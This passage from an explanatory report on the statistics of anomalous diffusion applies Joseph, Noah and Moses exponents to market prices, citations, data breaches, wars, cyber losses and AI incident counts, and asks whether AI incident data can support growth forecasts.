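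In *Moses, Noah and Joseph Effects in Lévy Walks*, Aghion, Meyer and colleagues (2020) derived the rule for a much wider class of processes with *J* above 1/2. In outline, the variance of a running total is the number of increments, times their average square, times the sum of the correlations between an increment and those near it. These three quantities grow as *t*, *t*^(2*L* + 2*M* − 2) and *t*^(2*J* − 1), so the variance grows as *t*^(2*J* + 2*L* + 2*M* − 2) and its square root as *t*^(*J* + *L* + *M* − 1). This derivation assumes that the variance of the total is finite, and Aghion and colleagues say that other cases still need a rigorous derivation.

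### Tests on simulated processes

Chen and colleagues simulated 52 processes with known exponents, generating 100,000 histories of a million steps for each. Fitting a straight line on a log-log plot gives biased exponents unless the histories are very long, so Chen and colleagues fitted the main power of *t* together with a correction term that matters less as *t* grows. The rescaled range cannot measure *J* for heavy-tailed processes with negative correlation. For the other 46 processes, the sum of the three exponents matched the separately measured *H* to within about 0.002.

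| Simulated process | *J* | *L* | *M* | *J* + *L* + *M* − 1 | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random walk | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Long memory | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Long memory, shrinking increments | 0.699 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Heavy tails, shrinking increments | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.300 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Long memory, heavy tails, growing increments | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.898 |

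An *H* of 1/2 does not rule out any of the effects. Long memory and shrinking increments can cancel, so that the running total spreads like an ordinary random walk.

### Share prices during the trading day

Chen and colleagues used real one-minute prices of three American exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares. The funds track the S&P 500, the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the Nasdaq-100. The data cover 2,500 trading days, about ten years, and each day counts as one history. For each minute of the day, the team subtracted the average price change across all the days to remove any regular tendency to rise or fall at that time. They then analysed two periods, 30 to 190 minutes and 260 to 380 minutes after the market opened, in which the typical size of a price change followed a power law.

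| Fund and time of day | *J* | *L* | *M* | *J* + *L* + *M* − 1 | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, morning | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.290 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Dow Jones, morning | 0.502 | 0.497 | 0.287 | 0.286 | 0.29 |
| Nasdaq-100, morning | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.295 | 0.296 | 0.29 |
| S&P 500, afternoon | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.552 | 0.564 | 0.55 |
| Dow Jones, afternoon | 0.499 | 0.50 | 0.552 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
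| Nasdaq-100, afternoon | 0.501 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

In the morning figures for the S&P 500 fund, for example, the median sum of absolute price changes grew as *t*^0.790, so *M* is 0.790 − 0.5 = 0.290. The median sum of squares grew as *t*^0.587, so *L* + *M* is (0.587 + 1)/2 = 0.793, and *L* is 0.793 − 0.290 = 0.503.

An *M* of 0.29 means that price changes become smaller as the morning goes on. Between the 10th and the 160th minute of the morning stretch, the typical one-minute change falls by about 44%. In the afternoon it grows by about 14% between the 10th and the 120th minute. The unusual *H* came from the Moses effect alone, with no contribution from long memory or heavy tails.

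This matters for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information, so that past price changes do not help predict later ones. Some researchers had treated any *H* other than 1/2 as evidence against it. Chen and colleagues argue that *J* is the proper test, because only *J* measures correlation. The three funds' results on that test were consistent with the hypothesis. An unusual spread in the running total of incidents would be equally weak evidence that one month's incidents influence the next.

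A window of 160 minutes is very short compared with a million simulated steps. To test whether that was a problem, the team simulated a market model with *M* = 0.3 over 370 steps, which they calculated to be comparable to 160 minutes. They recovered an *M* of 0.300, with *J* and *L* within 0.003 of 1/2. However, the exponents do not identify the process, because two models can share all of them even though large price changes cluster in only one. The results also describe only change within the day, because the method treats every day, from the first year to the last, as a repetition of the same process.

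Analysts who use one long series instead usually slide a window along it and pool all the increments, whatever time of day they come from. Three members of the same team, Bassler, Gunaratne and McCauley, had already shown in *Empirically Based Modeling in the Social Sciences and Spurious Stylized Facts* (2007) that this creates two false results if the increments change with time.

One false result is an apparent excess of extreme values. Suppose price changes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 in half of all minutes and 1 in the other half. The pooled changes have a standard deviation of 2.24, and about 0.14% of them lie more than four standard deviations from zero. That is about 23 times as many as in a normal distribution, although no single minute has heavy tails. Bassler and colleagues argue that Mandelbrot's finding of heavy tails in cotton prices was really evidence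 of increments that change with time. Pooling monthly incident counts from quiet early years and busy recent ones would produce the same apparent excess. The other false result is an exponent of 1/2. The size of the increments hardly changes within a short window, so the spread grows as the square root of the window's length whatever the true *H*.

### Citations to scientific papers

Zamani, Aghion and colleagues (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion in the citation time series of scientific publications*, tracked citations to papers published between 1974 and 1978, following each paper for 34 years. The sample included 506,641 papers in physics, 119,704 in social science and 368,989 in technology. They treated each paper as one history, with its age as the time and its citations in a given year as the increment.

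They also analysed the most cited papers separately. In physics these were the papers with more than 900 citations, about 130 papers or 0.026% of the total. In social science the threshold was 400. Their results table omits *M*, but subtracting *J* and *L* from the sum gives its values.

| Papers | *J* | *L* | *M* | *J* + *L* + *M* − 1 | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, all | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
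| Physics, most cited | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Social science, all | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Social science, most cited | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 1.26 |

The clearest finding is that most papers gather fewer citations each year until they are forgotten, while the most cited papers gather more. *M* is therefore well below 1/2 for all papers together but well above 1/2 for the most cited. The average for all papers describes a typical paper and hides the growth in this small group.

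Some of that contrast arises because Zamani and colleagues grouped papers by total citations after 34 years, which favours papers whose citations grew. An analyst who measured the trend only in the AI products with the most incidents to date would also be selecting for growth. The papers also all appeared within five years of one another, so they reached any given age at about the same time. *M* therefore includes any growth in the number of papers that could cite them and in the database's coverage, just as growth in an incident count includes changes in use and recording.

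The values of *M* are also uncertain because the citations do not follow a single power law. Average yearly citations to physics papers fell roughly as *t* to the power −0.61, which would make *M* about −0.11 instead of 0.10. The running total followed a power law only after about ten years.

#### Whether citations have long memory

A *J* of 0.92 looks like very strong memory, and Zamani and colleagues interpret it as popular papers staying popular. They measured how much a paper's running total of citations rises over a span of years, averaged the square of that rise, and assumed this average grows as the span to the power 2*J*. Unlike the rescaled range, their method does not subtract the paper's average first, which makes a great difference for a count.

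If a paper receives independent Poisson counts averaging 25 citations a year, the average squared rise in its total is 650 over one year (25² plus a variance of 25) and 62,750 over ten years (250² plus 250). This 97-fold growth corresponds to a *J* of 0.99, although no year influences the next. *Unravelling the origins of anomalous diffusion* (Vilk, Aghion and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result, a *J* of 1, for a simulated random walk with a steady drift in one direction. The rescaled range avoids this problem because it measures deviations from the history's own average.

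Citations may well have long memory, since readers find papers through other papers that cite them. But this measurement cannot separate that effect from lasting differences between good and bad papers, or from the fact that counts are positive.

#### Whether citations have heavy tails

The two pieces of evidence on heavy tails disagree. Zamani and colleagues plotted how many papers received each number of citations in a single year, 20 years after publication. The curve fell as the number of citations to the power −3.2, so the chance of exceeding a given number falls with an exponent, α, of about 2.2. Because α is just above 2, the variance is finite and there is no Noah effect. Yet *L* was 0.85, which implies an α of only 1.18.

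Their explanation is that the most cited papers are too few to reveal the true shape of the tail but still affect the sum of squares. That is possible, but mixing unlike papers can also raise *L* without any heavy tail. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 papers receive exactly 2/√*t* citations in year *t*, and the other receives exactly 200 every year. Nothing here is random, and no paper receives more than 200 citations in a year. The average paper's running total grows as the square root of time, so *M* is zero. The average squared deviation stays close to 4 every year (200² ÷ 10,000), so its sum grows in proportion to *t*. Then 2*L* + 2*M* − 1 = 1, which makes *L* equal to 1.

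The results for the most cited papers, a more uniform group, support this reading: *L* dropped to 0.58 in physics and 0.53 in social science. Zamani and colleagues averaged the sums of squares across papers, whereas Chen and colleagues took the median, which the one exceptional paper in the example would not have affected. The data therefore do not prove the Noah effect.

### Animals, molecules and random-walk models

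Vilk and colleagues tested the method more widely, on seven systems ranging from dye molecules in thin films of water to a migrating stork. They analysed 16 data sets, each with between 67 and 1,142 histories. The sum of the three exponents predicted the measured *H* to within 10%, except for a few very small values of *H*, where the measurement error was larger than the difference between the predicted and measured values.

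Several of these data sets came from one black-winged kite, which the team tracked for 164 days. They treated each flight as a separate history, which gave them 107 commuting flights and 587 local searches. The two kinds of flight differed so much that pooled estimates would have described neither. Commuting flights had strong positive correlation (*J* of 0.80 to 0.87) and almost no other effect, because the bird flew straight to its destination at a steady speed. Searches had negative correlation (*J* = 0.24), because the bird kept turning back, along with a Moses effect and a mild Noah effect.

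The effects nearly cancelled in real harvester ants. Between 100 and 400 seconds into a foraging trip, their *H* was 0.47, close to that of an ordinary random walk. But *J* was 0.59 because the ants still tended to keep their direction, and *M* was 0.35 because they were slowing down to search for seeds or handle them.

Vilk and colleagues also describe three conditions that affect the results. Recording should begin when the process does, because *M* and often *L* depend on how late it starts. The set of histories has to be large, since removing even a few can change the exponents of a process that drifts. Measurements should also be more frequent than the natural pace of the process. They chose the time ranges for their power laws by eye, and many covered much less than a factor of 100, so the exponents may not hold outside those ranges.

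#### One mechanism can produce several effects

The three exponents measure separate features of the data, but a single cause can change more than one of them. One example is a particle that jumps at random and waits between jumps, with waiting times so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite. The longer the process has run, the longer the current wait is likely to be, so jumps become rarer and *M* falls below 1/2. Since the particle stands still most of the time, almost any jump is extreme by comparison, which raises *L* above 1/2. In one such simulation, Vilk and colleagues measured an *M* of 0.27 and an *L* of 0.62. The same could happen with a product that causes an incident only every few years, because its record would be almost all zeros.

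Under these conditions, *L* no longer measures the tail of a fixed distribution. Meyer and colleagues found a Noah effect in a process whose increments always lie between −1 and 1. Most increments shrank so much over time that the rest became extreme by comparison. A monthly incident count also has practical limits, but they do not guarantee a measured *L* of 1/2.

Recent extensions of the theory are consistent with this. *Complete Decomposition of Anomalous Diffusion in Variable speed Generalized Lévy Walks* (Bera and Bassler, 2025) models walkers that move for random, heavy-tailed lengths of time and change speed as they go. In earlier models of this type *L* never exceeded 1, but here it has no upper limit. The decomposition fails where the average squared speed becomes infinite. In the rest-and-move model of *Decomposition of Anomalous Diffusion in two-state random walks*, movement at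 constant speed has only the Joseph effect. Adding rests with an infinite mean length produces the other two effects in most cases. If rests and movements both have finite mean lengths, only the Joseph effect remains.

Researchers can sometimes remove one effect by design. *Structural and hydrodynamic controls on fluid travel time distributions across fracture networks* examines why some water takes extremely long to pass through cracked rock. The simulations covered a large area and released particles in proportion to the flow, which kept the distribution of speeds nearly constant along the way and minimised the Moses effect. That left only the Noah and Joseph effects to separate. Dividing incident counts by exposure would similarly remove the part of the drift that comes from growing use.

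### Whether incident data could supply many histories

An incident database provides only one history, and a longer record would not fully make up for that. *Conditional Ergodicity and Universal Fluctuations in Weak Ergodicity Breaking* (2026) describes materials in which averages along single particle tracks differ strongly from one track to another, even after long measurement, so any one track would give a misleading picture of the rest.

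Analysts could instead split the database into many parts, but the parts would have to follow roughly the same process, begin at a known time and vary independently of one another. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting rainfall records by year and solar flares by the sun's eleven-year cycle, but AI incidents have no such natural cycle. If analysts split the database into weeks, they would learn only how incidents vary within a week.

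Companies or products are the most promising candidates, because each product has a release date, just as each paper has a publication date. Each company would have few incidents, but averaging over many companies can compensate. The AI Incident Database's 362 incidents for 2025 amount to about 30 a month, or 0.6 a month per company if spread evenly over 50 companies. For one such company with a constant rate, comparing the running totals after 12 and 36 months would give *M* with a standard error of about 0.28, too large to distinguish growth from decline. Averaging over 50 identical and independent companies would reduce the error to about 0.04.

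Real companies are neither identical nor independent. A few products have far more users than the others, and mixing them could raise *L* as it did in the citation example. Dividing by use would help, but only where usage figures are public. Companies also share the same press and database editors. If the editors start finding twice as many incidents, every company's count doubles, and averaging over more companies does not reduce that error.

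Countries are less suitable. They have no obvious starting date, and people in most of them use the same few products. Differences between countries would also largely reflect how incidents are recorded, which favours news in English.

Different kinds of harm are hardly repetitions of one process. Self-driving crashes depend on miles driven and deepfake scams on what criminals find profitable, so there is little reason to expect the two to change in the same way as they age. Many kinds of harm also have no clear beginning, and one incident may belong to several kinds. Analyzing each kind separately is still worthwhile, for the reason the kite's two types of flight illustrate, but it gives only one history per kind, and those histories aren't comparable.

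### Why *M* is a poor measure of growth in a count

Even with enough histories, *M* means something different for counts than for share prices. Price changes can be positive or negative, so their absolute sizes measure how much prices fluctuate. A count is never negative, so its absolute size is the count itself, and the sum of absolute increments is the running total. Unless the analyst first subtracts the average, *M* measures growth in that average and not the scatter around it.

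If monthly incidents follow a Poisson distribution whose average grows in proportion to time, the running total grows as *t*², which gives an *M* of 1.5. Subtracting the average leaves only the scatter, which grows as the square root of the average, so *M* falls to 1. If the counts instead follow a negative binomial distribution with a fixed *k*, the scatter eventually grows in proportion to the average, and *M* stays near 1.5 after the subtraction. With *k* = 5, the standard deviation rises from 46 to 180 when the average rises from 100 to 400, compared with a rise from 10 to 20 under the Poisson model.

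Chen and colleagues could subtract the average at each minute because they had 2,500 days to average over. An analyst with a single history has to choose a trend curve and subtract that instead. If the curve is wrong, the leftover trend will look like long memory, as it can in temperature records.

Exponential growth has no fixed *M* because *M* comes from the slope on a log-log plot, which increases in proportion to time when growth is exponential. For a count that grows by a constant 55% a year, the slope after *t* years is 0.44*t* (0.44 is the natural logarithm of 1.55). Without subtracting the average, an analyst would find an *M* of about 1.4 around year 2, 2.7 around year 5 and 4.9 around year 10.

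The estimate of *M* also depends on which year counts as year 1. The AI Incident Database's totals rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. That rise gives an *M* of about 1.3 if year 1 is 2023, and about 2.7 if it is 2020, when the database began. The annual growth rate is about 55% in both cases.

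## Data breaches and wars, where a few events carry most of the harm

Researchers have long records of the harm done by individual data breaches and wars. That makes these events a better place to look for heavy tails (the Noah effect) than the share prices and citations, which gave no firm evidence of them. The median malicious breach in one American database exposed about 3,000 records, and the largest exposed 130 million. The smallest wars in the standard dataset killed 1,000 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. When sizes vary this much, one event can account for most of a year's total.

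### Ten years of American data breaches

In the mid-2010s, security companies reported steep rises in stolen data. Symantec, for example, put the rise in exposed records between 2012 and 2013 at 493%. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, asked whether anything had really changed. They used the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list of 4,571 breaches that became public in the United States between 2005 and September 2015. Of these, 2,253 had an estimate of the number of records exposed.

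Edwards and colleagues compared breach sizes with more than 20 distributions. Only the lognormal fitted, which means that the logarithm of breach size follows a normal curve. Things that grow by percentages, as companies do, tend to have lognormal sizes. The number of breaches per day varied far too much for a Poisson distribution but fitted a negative binomial. The extra variation may arise because different kinds of breach have different rates, or because companies prefer to announce bad news on Fridays and before holidays.

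To look for a trend, the team let the typical size and the daily average follow a curve over time, with a penalty for each extra bend. A flat line scored best in every case, including when they kept only breaches of at least 500,000 records.

| | Malicious breaches | Negligent breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 781 | 1,412 |
| Median records exposed | 3,141 | 383 |
| Average per day | 0.20 | 0.36 |
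| Trend in size or frequency | None found | None found |

Symantec's figure had included one breach of 200 million records that later turned out to involve 3.1 million, and correcting it lowers the rise to 282%. In 10,000 histories simulated from this trendless model, the yearly total of exposed records rose by at least that much in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. The total should therefore be expected to nearly quadruple about once every six years, even with no underlying trend.

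Edwards and colleagues make a similar point about the number of breaches, which Symantec had reported as rising by 62%. They put the chance of such a rise at 14.0%, which is hard to reconcile with their fitted values. If daily counts are independent and average 0.20, there should be about 73 malicious breaches a year, with a standard deviation of about 9. A 62% rise should then occur in fewer than 1% of year-to-year comparisons. Heavy tails can explain a large swing in the number of records but not in the number of breaches.

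The finding of no trend does not rule out growth. Breach sizes vary so much that, by a rough calculation from the fitted values, the method would have missed growth of up to about 10% a year in the size of the typical malicious breach, enough to nearly triple it over the decade. The method would also have missed growth of up to about 3.5% a year in the number of malicious breaches. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth curve can also miss a recent jump.

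Even with a steady process, the forecast of harm was very uncertain. At a flat $201 per record, the model's estimate of the cost of breaches over the next three years ranged from $8.9 billion to $179 billion. With another formula, in which cost grows as the 0.76 power of the number of records, the range was $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion.

### How to test a tail

Lognormal sizes do not count as a Noah effect, but Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette had earlier found a power law when they looked at only the largest breaches in a related dataset. The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters most for events larger than any so far. In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out the usual procedure for choosing between them.

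1. **Choose a threshold.** A power law usually describes only the largest events. The analyst tries many thresholds, fits a power law to the events above each one, and keeps the threshold where the fitted and observed distributions are closest.
2. **Estimate α.** With *n* events of size *x* above the threshold, the estimate of the tail exponent is

   **α = *n* / (sum of log(*x* / threshold))**

   and its standard error is about α/√*n*.
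3. **Check the fit.** The analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted power law and refits each one. If fewer than 10% of them fit as badly as the real data, the power law is implausible.
4. **Compare it with a lognormal.** The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each distribution and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose five incidents cost $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million, and the threshold is $1 million. The logarithms of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20 add up to 5.66, so the estimate of α is 5/5.66, or 0.88, with a standard error of 0.39. The true α could easily be 0.6, which makes the mean infinite, or 1.5, which makes it finite. The standard error understates the uncertainty, because it treats the threshold as known.

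Papers often quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger than α by one. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) reports density exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, which correspond to α between 1.5 and 2.5. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, so this range includes both finite and infinite variance. The paper also reports that the small number of events weakens the statistical support for its fits, and that the exponent fell temporarily during the deadlier periods. The tail of a distribution can therefore drift, as its average can.

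The fourth step seldom gives a clear answer because a wide lognormal looks much like a power law over the range of the data. The lognormal fitted to malicious breaches has a median of 3,141 records, and the logarithm of breach size has a standard deviation of 3.28. Above a million records, this curve nearly matches a power law with an α of 0.85.

| Of 1,000 breaches above 1 million records, how many exceed | Lognormal | Power law, α = 0.85 |
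|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 176 | 141 |
| 100 million | 20 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The database held 93 malicious breaches of 500,000 records or more. For a sample of that size, the lognormal predicts about 11 above 10 million records and the power law about 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both predict about one above 100 million. The two curves separate only beyond the largest recorded breach, where there are no data to compare them with.

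### Averages that settle slowly or never

For independent events with an α between 1 and 2, the spread of a sum of *n* sizes grows as *n* to the power 1/α. Dividing by *n* gives the error in the average:

**error of the average ∝ *n*^(−(1 − 1/α))**

With an α of 1.5 the error shrinks as the cube root of *n*, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

| α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
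| Above 2 | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times |
| 1 or below | No amount is enough |

When α is below 1, the mean is infinite and the typical total harm grows as *n* to the power 1/α, faster than the number of events, *n*. If α is 0.74, doubling the number of events typically multiplies total harm by about 2.6 and raises the average harm per event by about 28%. An analyst could conclude that events are getting worse, when the average has risen only because a longer record tends to include rarer, more harmful events.

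The average of lognormal data converges at the ordinary rate, but it can still take too much data to be useful. For the malicious breaches, the fitted curve has a mean of about 680,000 records, 216 times the median, and a standard deviation about 216 times the mean. Estimating the mean to within 10% (one standard error) would take about 4.7 million breaches, or about 64,000 years of data at 73 breaches a year. Whether the variance is infinite or just very large therefore makes little difference to a forecast for the next decade.

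### Wars and the long peace

Records of war go back further than records of data breaches, and researchers argue more heatedly about their trends. Few large wars between states have occurred since 1945, a pattern that historians call the long peace. Clauset asked whether this shows that the risk of war has fallen in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), and explained the analysis further in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

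Clauset started with a model that Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, proposed in the 1940s. In it, wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and their battle deaths follow a fixed power law. Clauset tested the model on 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and both parts fit the data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For the 51 wars above a threshold of 7,061 deaths, α was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.

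With α this low, the model's mean is infinite. The world's population limits how many people a real war can kill, but that limit is far above anything in the data. Under the best fit, a war above the threshold has about a 1.6% chance of causing at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. About 52 wars begin per century and just over half pass the threshold, so the chance of at least one war that large in a hundred years is about 37%. Clauset averaged over many refitted versions of the model and got 43%.

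He then counted the large wars, which he defined as the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were half as frequent after 1939 as before. To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. About 62% of these histories contained at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. That percentage is higher because the lull could fall anywhere in the record. For a 64-year period chosen in advance, a simple Poisson calculation with 24 large wars in 181 years gives a probability of about 15%. Neither figure is low enough to suggest that the long peace is unusual.

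Clauset also extended the post-war pattern into the future and concluded in the 2018 paper that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even if no large war had started anywhere after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner.

The test hardly depends on the heavy tail of war sizes, though Clauset connects the result with it. Each simulated war has about a one-in-four chance of being large, whether the largest killed 50,000 people or 16 million. The wait is long because large wars are rare. Heavy tails would matter much more to a test of total deaths, because the Second World War would dominate the total.

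Because large wars are rare, the data are also weak evidence that the risk has stayed constant. Five large wars in 64 years are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from one every 5.5 years to one every 39 years. That range runs from slightly above the pre-1940 rate to about a sixth of it. Clauset acknowledges that he can rule out only a dramatic change, so his remark that the probability of a large war "appears to have remained constant" goes further than his evidence supports.

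Researchers who believe in a real decline, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, cite evidence besides the number of wars, such as a long fall in many kinds of violence and causes that could make war less likely, including democracy, alliances, trade and international organisations. Many of them also divide deaths by population. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

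Part of this disagreement is about which quantity matters. Deaths per person measure an individual's risk of dying in a war, which can fall while the chance of another world war stays the same. The rest is about how strong the evidence on causes is. If democracies do fight each other less, that is a reason to expect fewer wars now, without waiting for another century of data. But alliances can also break up and democracies can fail, which can make war more likely. Clauset also suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more war elsewhere.

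### Losses from cyberattacks

Insurers worry more about a single event that hits thousands of companies at once than about a large loss at one company. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to estimate how often such events happen. Only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years had caused losses of about $800 million or more, too few to fit a tail, so they added smaller events of the same kind from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used a language model to group claims whose descriptions pointed to a common cause, which produced more than 150 events covering over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the labelled claims by hand and found four errors.

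Henderson and colleagues measured the size of an event by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test, with an α of 0.74 (a density exponent of 1.74), so events above a given size become about 5.5 times as rare when that size is multiplied by ten. A comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive but slightly favoured the lognormal. They used the power law because they wanted a worst case.

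| Size compared with the largest event of 2020–2024 | Average time between events | Standard deviation across refitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The largest event was the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues treat it as a $2 billion loss and expect a $200 billion loss about once every 206 years, which they consider manageable for insurers. That estimate is probably too long, because it averages waiting times across refitted models, and a few models with thin tails and extremely long waits pull it upwards. Averaging the yearly probabilities instead would always give a shorter wait. With the best-fit α of 0.74 and a four-year wait for an event the size of MOVEit, the wait for one a hundred times as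 large is about 127 years.

The model also fits the past poorly. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events since 1998 have been at least ten times as large, while the model predicts about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses fell between 1998 and 2004. But that suggests the rate of catastrophes has changed, and a model fitted to five recent years can't be used to predict whether it will change back.

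The number of victims is also only a proxy for financial loss. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that two events with equally many victims can differ tenfold in cost. If losses grow as the number of victims to some power *b*, the tail exponent for losses is α/*b*, where α is the exponent for victims. The second cost formula for data breaches has a *b* of 0.76, which raises the exponent from 0.74 to 0.98, just below 1, the threshold above which the mean is finite.

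### Whether AI incidents are becoming more severe

There is much less evidence about how severe AI incidents are. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that the upper bound of incident severity "appears to be rising". Their index of incidents relative to use measures frequency, and they support the claim about severity with examples. In 2022 a chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 and 2026 families sued over deaths, and other plaintiffs sued over the unauthorised practice of law.

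The worst case on record tends to get worse as cases accumulate, even if the distribution of severity never changes. The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by a factor of 2.4 between 2023 and 2025. The largest of *n* events typically grows as *n*^(1/α), so that increase alone would make the worst incident of the year about 1.8 times as severe with an α of 1.5, and 3.3 times as severe with an α of 0.74. Showing that the distribution itself has changed would require data on losses in dollars or lives for many incidents, including minor ones.

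Apart from the examples, Trout and colleagues have two reasons to expect worse incidents. Agents are gaining capability faster than reliability, so people trust them with tasks where a mistake does more harm. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could harm many customers at once. These are plausible reasons to expect a heavier tail in the future, but they do not show how heavy it is today.

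### A sudden rise in Japanese breach reports

A model of severity estimates how large an event is likely to be once it happens. It does not capture sudden changes in how often events happen, such as the one in Japan in the autumn of 2026. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering it, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The regulator received fewer than 200 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in each month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The article attributes many of the attacks to hackers using AI tools.

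The regulator's table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"; Personal Information Protection Commission, 2026), also groups the reports by number of people affected.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | More than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
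| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

Extrapolating the trend would also have failed. Reports rose by 29% from August to September, and the same growth the next month would have meant about 200 reports in the first 16 days of October.

In Japan, leaks affecting more than a million people were about 13 times as frequent in October as from April to September. Most of the increase came from a 7.5-fold rise in the number of reports per day. The share of reports involving more than a million people also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%, but the evidence for this change in severity is weaker because nearly a quarter of the October reports gave no number of people and the figures are preliminary. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since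 April* (2026) notes that its total counts many people more than once, so the total is an imprecise measure of harm.

Several reports can also come from one attack. When a contractor loses a client's data, both may report the loss, and an attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers. The regulator's table does not show how many attacks led to the 830 reports, so the number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports.

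*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that an attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of them had filed a report, this one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. A survey by MM Research Institute, which counts breaches differently, found only 237 cases in all of November.

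A count can therefore have a heavy tail when it has one entry per victim instead of one per event. If the number of victims per attack has a tail like the one Henderson and colleagues found, with an α of 0.74, then the monthly number of reports has the same tail, and even its average will not converge. To forecast it, an analyst would need to count attacks and victims per attack separately.

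## The AI Incident Database and the forecast of a six- to elevenfold rise

Nobody is required to report incidents to the AI Incident Database, whereas Japanese companies must by law report data leaks within days. The database's entries come from news stories found by members of the public and a small group of editors, so its totals depend on how hard those people search as well as on how much harm AI does. In January 2026, a team whose project began at a forecasting hackathon used the database to predict that the number of recorded incidents per year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

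### How news stories become incidents

According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors accept "alleged" harms and near harms without having to prove them, which is why so many incident titles contain the word "reportedly". One near harm is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. If a danger has not yet led to any event, the editors call it an "issue" and put it on a separate list. By late 2022, a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022).

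Anyone can submit a news story. An editor decides whether it describes a new incident, which gets its own ID number, or adds to one already in the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counted 962 incidents from 4,743 reports, or about five reports each. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters, but the forecasters found that one person had compiled half of the reports.

It is often hard to decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could count the scandal as one incident or count the harm to each family separately. The database has one entry for the scandal and one for an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. But it has separate entries for two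 sets of fake airport videos from Kosovo, one showing voters who support the politician Albin Kurti and the other showing voters who oppose him.

### Annual totals and late entries

Each incident has three dates: when it happened, when the first news report appeared, and when an editor created the entry. The annual totals use the incident date, so they can go back to 2012, eight years before the database opened. A chart listed in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* shows the lag between the incident and the first report. An editor may not create the entry until years after that report, and this delay also affects the totals.

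| Year of incident | Total in the AI Index | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | |
| 2024 | 233 | 56% |
| 2025 | 362 | 55% |

Other counts for the same year differ. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025. Stanford HAI gave 233 for 2024 in both its 2025 and 2026 reports, although editors added 21 more incidents from that year between November 2025 and July 2026 alone.

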